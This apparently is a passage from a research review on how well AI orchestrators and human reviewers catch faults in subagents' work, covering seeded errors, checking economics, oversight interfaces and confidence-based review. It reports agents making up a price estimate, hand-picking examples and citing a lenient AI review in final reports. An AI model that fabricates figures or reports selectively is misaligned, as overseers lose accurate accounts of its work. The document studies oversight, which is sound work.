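The test should report several counts separately. Catches and false alarms measure the check. Successful repairs, and correct results that the orchestrator broke by having them redone, measure what happens after the check. If the orchestrator mentions a fault but leaves it in the final answer, the fault should count as an escaped error, with a note that the orchestrator noticed it.

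The last count is human minutes, the time people spend reviewing results the orchestrator escalates and rechecking those it accepts. This count is needed because an orchestrator could get a perfect catch rate by escalating everything. Researchers should compare the total with the time a person needs to check the same work without an orchestrator, because handling escalations can take more time than the orchestrator saves.

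The share of faulty results matters too. In the BOBA-Bench reviews, half of the code was wrong. An orchestrator that encounters so many faults may judge results more harshly than it would in ordinary use, where perhaps 5% or 15% are faulty. A test with a realistic share has to be much larger. Measuring a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 140 faulty results, which means more than 900 results in total if 15% are faulty. The test needs still more if several errors come from the same job, because those errors are not independent.

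Because saved results fix the briefs, the test leaves out the errors an orchestrator causes by writing poor briefs, such as the vague request to research the semiconductor shortage in Anthropic's early system. A second version could let each orchestrator write its own briefs for the same pool of subagents. Graders would then judge each result against the user's request rather than the brief. Each orchestrator would face different errors, so the researchers should report the share of faulty results beside the catch rate. An orchestrator that writes clear briefs may have fewer errors to catch, and those that remain may be harder to notice.

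Some of the material for such a test already exists. When Xiong and colleagues built ClawArena-Team, they tested its grading programs by producing a correct set of answers for each scenario and confirming that it passed. They then introduced at least two specific errors, such as replacing the name of a failed component in one scenario, and confirmed that the affected answers failed. This produced matched correct and incorrect answers in which the errors are known, but so far they have been used only to test the grading programs. Researchers could add work reports to these answers and give them to an orchestrator as results from subagents.

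### Whether seeded errors resemble natural ones

Seeded errors are useful because the researchers know what is wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents in the team that adopted it. This shows how far an error spreads, but not how often an orchestrator rejects one. The catch rate on seeded errors is only an estimate of the rate in real use, and there are reasons to expect that estimate to be too high.

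One reason is that a seeded error may not fit the work around it. If a researcher changes a total in a finished table, the rows no longer add up to it, and the subagent's report may still give the old figure. An orchestrator could catch the error by noticing the contradiction. When a subagent makes the mistake itself, its report and even its tests often repeat it. The agent that let Django accept 1 as a true-or-false value also wrote a test to go with its faulty check.

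Seeded errors may also differ in kind from naturally occurring ones. Changing a number or a name is easy, so a set of seeded errors could contain too many wrong values and too few omissions. Three quarters of the defective patches in Guo and colleagues' sample left out something necessary. Researchers can seed omissions by deleting a paragraph or a condition, but a deletion may leave traces, such as a reference to the deleted material.

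The most serious difference between natural and inserted errors is that a natural error comes from a model that may have the same misconceptions as the orchestrator. A fault that a person or a simple program inserts doesn't come from those misconceptions, so the orchestrator may notice it more easily. A test made only of inserted faults would therefore leave out the errors that subagents and orchestrators have in common.

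Seeded errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, so the catch rate in a test could be lower than in everyday use. For example, Xiong and colleagues designed the wrong transcripts in ClawArena-Team to be plausible, and an ordinary transcription error might be more obvious.

Researchers could make seeded errors more realistic by changing what the subagent receives instead of what it returns. For example, they could give it an outdated price list or remove a requirement from its brief. The subagent would then write a report that matches its faulty work, and the researchers would still know the cause of the error. This would not reproduce mistakes that come from the model's own misconceptions. To collect those, researchers need to run the same brief many times and keep the attempts that fail.

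Researchers can label natural errors automatically only where they have a good external check, so an evaluation that relies on these errors will contain mostly code, mathematics and questions with known answers. The labels can also be wrong. If an orchestrator rejects a result because of a real fault that the hidden tests don't cover, the evaluation will record a false alarm. Researchers should therefore examine a sample of the false alarms by hand before using the false-alarm rate.

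A test can include both seeded errors, which the testers insert, and natural errors, which the subagents make themselves, to show how much an orchestrator's detection rate differs between them. If the orchestrator catches 90% of the seeded errors and 50% of the natural ones on the same briefs, its developer should rely on the lower figure and treat the seeded errors as too easy. If the two rates are close across many briefs, the developer has some reason to use seeded errors for similar work that has no automatic check, such as summaries and plans. But the natural errors in that work may differ from those in the test, so people would still need to grade a sample of real results by hand.

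## What is left for people to recheck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides human effort into specifying a task, splitting it up, verifying the output and correcting errors. An orchestrator takes over the splitting and part of the verifying and correcting, but a person still has to specify the task and do the remaining checks and corrections.

Liang's simulations show what work could be left for people. In one pair of simulations, the agent can't infer what the person wants in 30% of the decisions, so the person has to specify those. With a fairly weak agent, the person spends about 0.84 units of effort per decision, including 0.30 on specifying, 0.05 on verifying and 0.49 on correcting. With a strong agent that fixes most of its own mistakes, the total falls to 0.36, but specifying still takes 0.30. Liang chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the numbers only illustrate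 how the work could shift.

Fixing a mistake can take time even when only a report is wrong, as in the disputes over false claims that Yang and colleagues studied.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, someone still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, make sure it can be stopped midway, and validate the result afterwards. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only 6 clearly described where a person or a rule could intervene, and only 2 described how to recover from a wrong action. Real systems may have controls that these documents leave out.

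### When a person rationally checks too little

Huang and colleagues, whose formula for the success of delegated work appeared earlier, also model how much effort a person puts into checking. The worker either does the task by hand or gives it to an AI system and decides how hard to check the result. As before, p is the chance that the AI's result is faulty, w is the chance that the worker's own attempt is right, and c is the catch rate, here the worker's. It rises with checking effort, but by less and less. The new terms are:

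- v, the cost to the worker of that checking effort
- K, the cost to the worker of doing the task by hand
- B, what the worker gains from a right result plus what they lose from a wrong one

When the worker finds a fault, they redo the task at cost K and succeed with probability w. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the worker only if:

p × c × (wB − K) > v

The employer usually has more at stake in the result than the worker does, and only part of the worker's effort counts against the employer. The table below uses the paper's formulas and default values. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker has 14 units at stake and the employer 26, and 30% of the worker's effort counts against the employer. Doing the task by hand takes this worker 2.5 units of effort. A full check takes 1 unit, but this worker catches only 23% of the errors.

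| What the worker does | Chance of a right result | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates and doesn't check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks fully | 71% | 2.7 | 6.1 |

The worker does best by accepting the AI's result unchecked, which is the worst option for the employer. The worker knows exactly how often the AI is wrong, but checking takes more effort than it is worth to them.

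In the model, a worker who is better at finding errors could find it worthwhile to catch 58% of them, with the same AI and the same stakes. That raises the chance of a right result to 80% and the value to the employer to 8.5. The same AI therefore makes one worker more valuable to the employer and another less so.

A better AI also gives people less reason to check. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, even the better checker would stop checking. The employer would be far better off than before, but would still gain from a check that caught 60% of the remaining errors.

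Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI are more likely to delegate too much to it. An orchestrator's approval could lead workers to delegate too much if they take it as stronger evidence than it is. One remedy in the paper's model is for the employer to reward checking, which leads more workers to check. To do this, the employer would need to see how much checking took place.

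Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about whole economies. They argue that releasing unchecked AI work can be rational for a company that keeps the gains while other people bear part of the harm. They also warn that automating entry-level work removes the practice that teaches people to check. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how much checking people skip.

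Huang and colleagues fit their model to one clinician from an existing set of diagnostic data. Across 38 cases, the clinician working alone got every finding right in 17, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got every finding right in 15 and took about a third less time. By the model's formula, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without help could easily be chance, and the researchers offer the example only to show how to fit the model.

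### What people miss in an agent's record

In Huang and colleagues' model, a person who tries harder catches more errors. In practice, the catch rate also depends on what the person is shown. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

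In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could read a long record of the agent's plan, actions and summaries, look at screenshots, and take over the browser.

| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart had only two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to some of the recipes |
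| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

In the aquarium task, the agent made up an estimate of the child's price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer, so the figures in the table include some errors that people saw and couldn't fix. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway.

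The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished answer: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a "specification", which combined a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The specification took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes compared with about six and a half for each of the others. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

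For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the specification to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when a participant found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
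| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. The time saved could also be chance, because its confidence interval includes zero. The evidence that people became more confident in their mistakes is somewhat stronger. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the interface's green check marks may have contributed. A check mark appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong.

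The published figures imply that participants accepted about 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, a catch rate of about 54%. In the example of 100 subtasks, an orchestrator that catches 60% of faults accepts 82.5 results, 6 of them faulty. If a person with a 54% catch rate rechecked all 82.5, 3.3% of them would still be wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer. People with more time or more at stake might do better.

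### Reviewing only what the tool is unsure about

People could spend more time on each result if they had fewer to recheck. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested whether people can use a tool's stated confidence to tell which parts of its output they can skip rechecking. Four models did six kinds of document work from financial firms, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling account balances. Ahuja ran each model three times in each of three setups, which produced 5,093 elements to score.

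The limit was that at most 1% of the elements could still be wrong after review. Ahuja tested it as follows:

1. Split the cases into two halves.
2. On one half, where the right answers are known, find a confidence threshold such that reviewing everything below it brings the error rate down to 1%.
3. Apply the same threshold to the other half, as a firm would do after a pilot.
4. Record how much a person would have to review there and whether the error rate stays within 1%.

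| Setup | Accuracy before review | Share a person reviews | Limit held | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also rereads and corrects its own output | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Having the tool state its confidence halved the amount people had to review but didn't make the tool more accurate. The setup with citations and confidence exceeded the error limit in 3 of 20 configurations and self-verification did so in 4, a difference too small to show that either was worse. These counts don't support Ahuja's conclusion that only self-verification exceeded the limit.

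The 44% figure also makes self-verification look better than it was. Ahuja calculated that with self-verification, a person who knew in advance where the errors were and set the threshold accordingly would still have had to review 47%. A real reviewer with less information reviewed only 44%, which suggests that part of the reduction in review came from skipping errors.

The 100% figure partly reflects how Ahuja defined the problem. Without confidence scores, the method cannot rank the output, so it requires a person to review everything. But every model extracted the fund terms without error in every setup, and a firm could have learned from a random sample that this work needed little review.

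The confidence scores were also only weakly informative. In a random pair of one right and one wrong element, the right one scored higher about 63% of the time with citations and confidence and 65% with self-verification, while guessing would give 50%. For summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%. The calculation also counts every error in the reviewed part as corrected. If people caught errors only at the rate found in the browser study, far more than 1% could remain.

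### Choosing what to recheck

A person can choose which accepted results to recheck by stated confidence, by the harm an error would do, by whether two checkers disagree, or at random. The table applies some of these methods to the 82.5 accepted results in the example, assuming the person finds every fault in what they recheck.

| What the person rechecks | Number of results | Faults found, out of 6 | Share still faulty |
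|---|---|---|---|
| 20 results at random | 20 | 1.5 | 5.5% |
| 20 results picked by a good signal | 20 | 5 | 1.2% |
| Results that an independent second checker rejects | 11 | 3.6 | 2.9% |
| The same, when the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 6 | 1.8 | 5.1% |
| 83% of the results at random | 69 | 5 | 1.2% |

If a signal places five of the six escaped errors among 20 results, a person who rechecks those 20 covers 24% of the work and leaves about 1.2% of it faulty. They would have to recheck about 83% of the work to do as well at random. To meet the 1% limit exactly, they would also need to recheck about 11 of the other 62.5 results, chosen at random. That makes 31 results in total, compared with 71 if all of them are chosen at random.

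**Random samples** are useful for estimating how many errors there are, though they are a poor way to find them. If a person finds no faults in 299 randomly chosen results, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results are faulty, provided they would have noticed any fault in the sample. The other methods in this section can't give such an estimate because the results they select are not typical.

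Risk matters when some errors do much more damage than others. A 1% chance of an error in a $50,000 payment has an expected loss of $500, while a 20% chance of a $10 error has an expected loss of $2. Rechecking the payment instead of the smaller item may leave more wrong results but prevent more harm. Shi and DiFranzo recommend placing checks where uncertainty is high and before actions that are consequential, that are hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the one who delegated them. They warn that asking for approval at every step leads to fatigue and superficial consent.

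Two checkers disagree on a small group of results, and many of those results are faulty. In the example, about a third of the results that only the second checker rejects are faulty, compared with 7.3% of all accepted results. But rechecking only the disagreements won't find faults that both checkers miss, so it finds half as many faults when the checkers' errors are correlated at 0.5 as when they are independent.

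### When the signal is wrong

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the results are right, so that results with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. A tool can be badly calibrated and still rank its results well. If it states 95% for work that is right 80% of the time and 85% for work that is right 60% of the time, a person who rechecks everything below 90% will skip a group in which one result in five is wrong. Setting the threshold on a labeled sample, as Ahuja did, solves this problem because it uses the measured accuracy at each score instead of taking the score at face value.

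A confidence threshold can't correct for a poor ranking of results. Suppose the 20 results with the lowest confidence scores contained five of the six escaped errors in the pilot, but contain only two of six in later work. The person who rechecks those 20 still believes that 1.2% of the accepted work is faulty, when the actual rate is 4.8% (4 of 82.5 results). Rechecking them is no better than rechecking a random 20 if the tool's scores are the same for right and wrong results, and it is worse if the scores are highest for the errors.

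This can happen when the work changes after the pilot or when a developer replaces the model. It can also happen with some kinds of error, since a subagent that misunderstood its brief may be just as confident in its answer as one that understood it. Both halves of Ahuja's test came from the same set of documents, so the test doesn't show how well a threshold works when a firm's documents change.

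The labels used to set a threshold can be wrong too. Ahuja's answer key had an error, so two models lost marks for a right answer and another looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Ahuja's automatic checks all passed, and the error was found only because the result looked implausible.

A person can detect a failing signal by also rechecking a few of the results it marks as safe. If they recheck 10 of the other 62.5 results at random in each job, then after five jobs and 50 rechecks they should expect to have found about 0.8 faults if the signal works as it did in the pilot, and 3.2 if it has failed in the way described above. These numbers are small, so it may take more jobs to be sure. Without these extra rechecks, the person would see only that the flagged results contain few errors, which could also mean that the work had improved.

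### When errors are rare

As described earlier, people tend to check less when errors are rare, which is a problem for any good orchestrator. Naito argues that judging a more accurate model's output takes less work partly because reviewers skip some of it. In Huang and colleagues' model, reviewers check less even without any lapse of attention, because each check is less likely to find an error.

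A better orchestrator can still leave fewer faults even if the person rechecking its work finds a smaller share of those it misses. Suppose there are 15 faults and a person rechecks everything the orchestrator accepts. An orchestrator that catches 60% misses 6, and if the person finds 90% of those, 0.6 remain on average. One that catches 95% misses 0.75 on average, and about 0.4 remain even if the person finds only half. The person's catch rate would have to fall below 20% before the better orchestrator left more faults. The more serious consequence is that a firm may keep counting on human review after reviewers have stopped catching much.

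Doing more work can cancel out the improvement. If the firm uses the better orchestrator to do twice as much work, it has nearly 0.8 undetected faults instead of 0.6, even though its error rate is lower. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether harm grows with the number of errors or with their share of the work.

Selective rechecking partly solves the problem because it makes errors more common in what the person sees. If a good signal selects 20 results and five are faulty, the person sees an error rate of 25%. With the 95% orchestrator, the same signal would raise the rate from about 1% to 3%. That is still low, so a firm could also add known faults to the person's queue to measure how many they catch. The firm would have to remove any added faults that the person missed before using the work.

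Rarity can't be the only reason people miss errors. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

### Code review under an AI mandate

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

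| | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, so these figures don't measure how much code went unchecked.

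The numbers fit a limit that Naito proposes for human review:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes to review properly, and C is the time reviewers have. When V × L is larger than C, reviewers must skip some items or spend less time on each. At this company, V roughly doubled relative to the number of reviewers, and L probably grew too because the pull requests were longer. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. But Naito limits the argument to high-stakes work that has no automatic test, and tests can check much of what a software company produces.

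A study by He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have replaced human review without loss, or human reviewers may have been catching few of the problems that lead to reversals. Many problems also don't lead to reversals, such as code that works but is hard to maintain, security flaws nobody has found yet, and faults that developers fix later without undoing the change.

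The company is also a favorable case, because it had adopted AI early and did not limit how much its developers could spend on the tools. A company with older software might see smaller gains. He and colleagues found a clear increase in output only in code collections created since 2022.

### Research that failed as a whole

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a way of doing research in which people choose the question and judge the quality while agents search the literature, run experiments and write drafts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much judging this leaves to people. They gave each of the questions behind two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and access to subagents. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results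 as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They may have been stricter because they knew an agent had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness failed in similar ways.

Selective rechecking of individual results would probably not have fixed these papers. The agents did the engineering well and provided code to reproduce their numbers, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But the agents made poor research decisions, dropping ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then drawing broad conclusions from the failures. One author called the step from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no signal could work "a huge leap".

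A reviewing subagent checked the agents' work, using only the finished paper and a conference review form. It did not accept any draft in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that one agent had hand-picked its examples. But it listed these objections beside many minor complaints, and the agents treated all of them, major and minor, as about equally important. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research.

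The subagent correctly rejected both papers, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how accurate its check was, because a subagent that rejected everything would have had the same record.

The agents also had external AI review tools. One recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the lenient review and cited it in their final reports. An orchestrator that settles such disagreements itself may therefore hide the most useful signal for a person deciding what to recheck. It could instead pass on the conflicting reviews, with the objections ranked by how much they affect the conclusion.

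A person would still have to judge the research. Kirgis and colleagues note that grading at this depth takes days of work by an expert in the exact question, which is why they could study only two papers.
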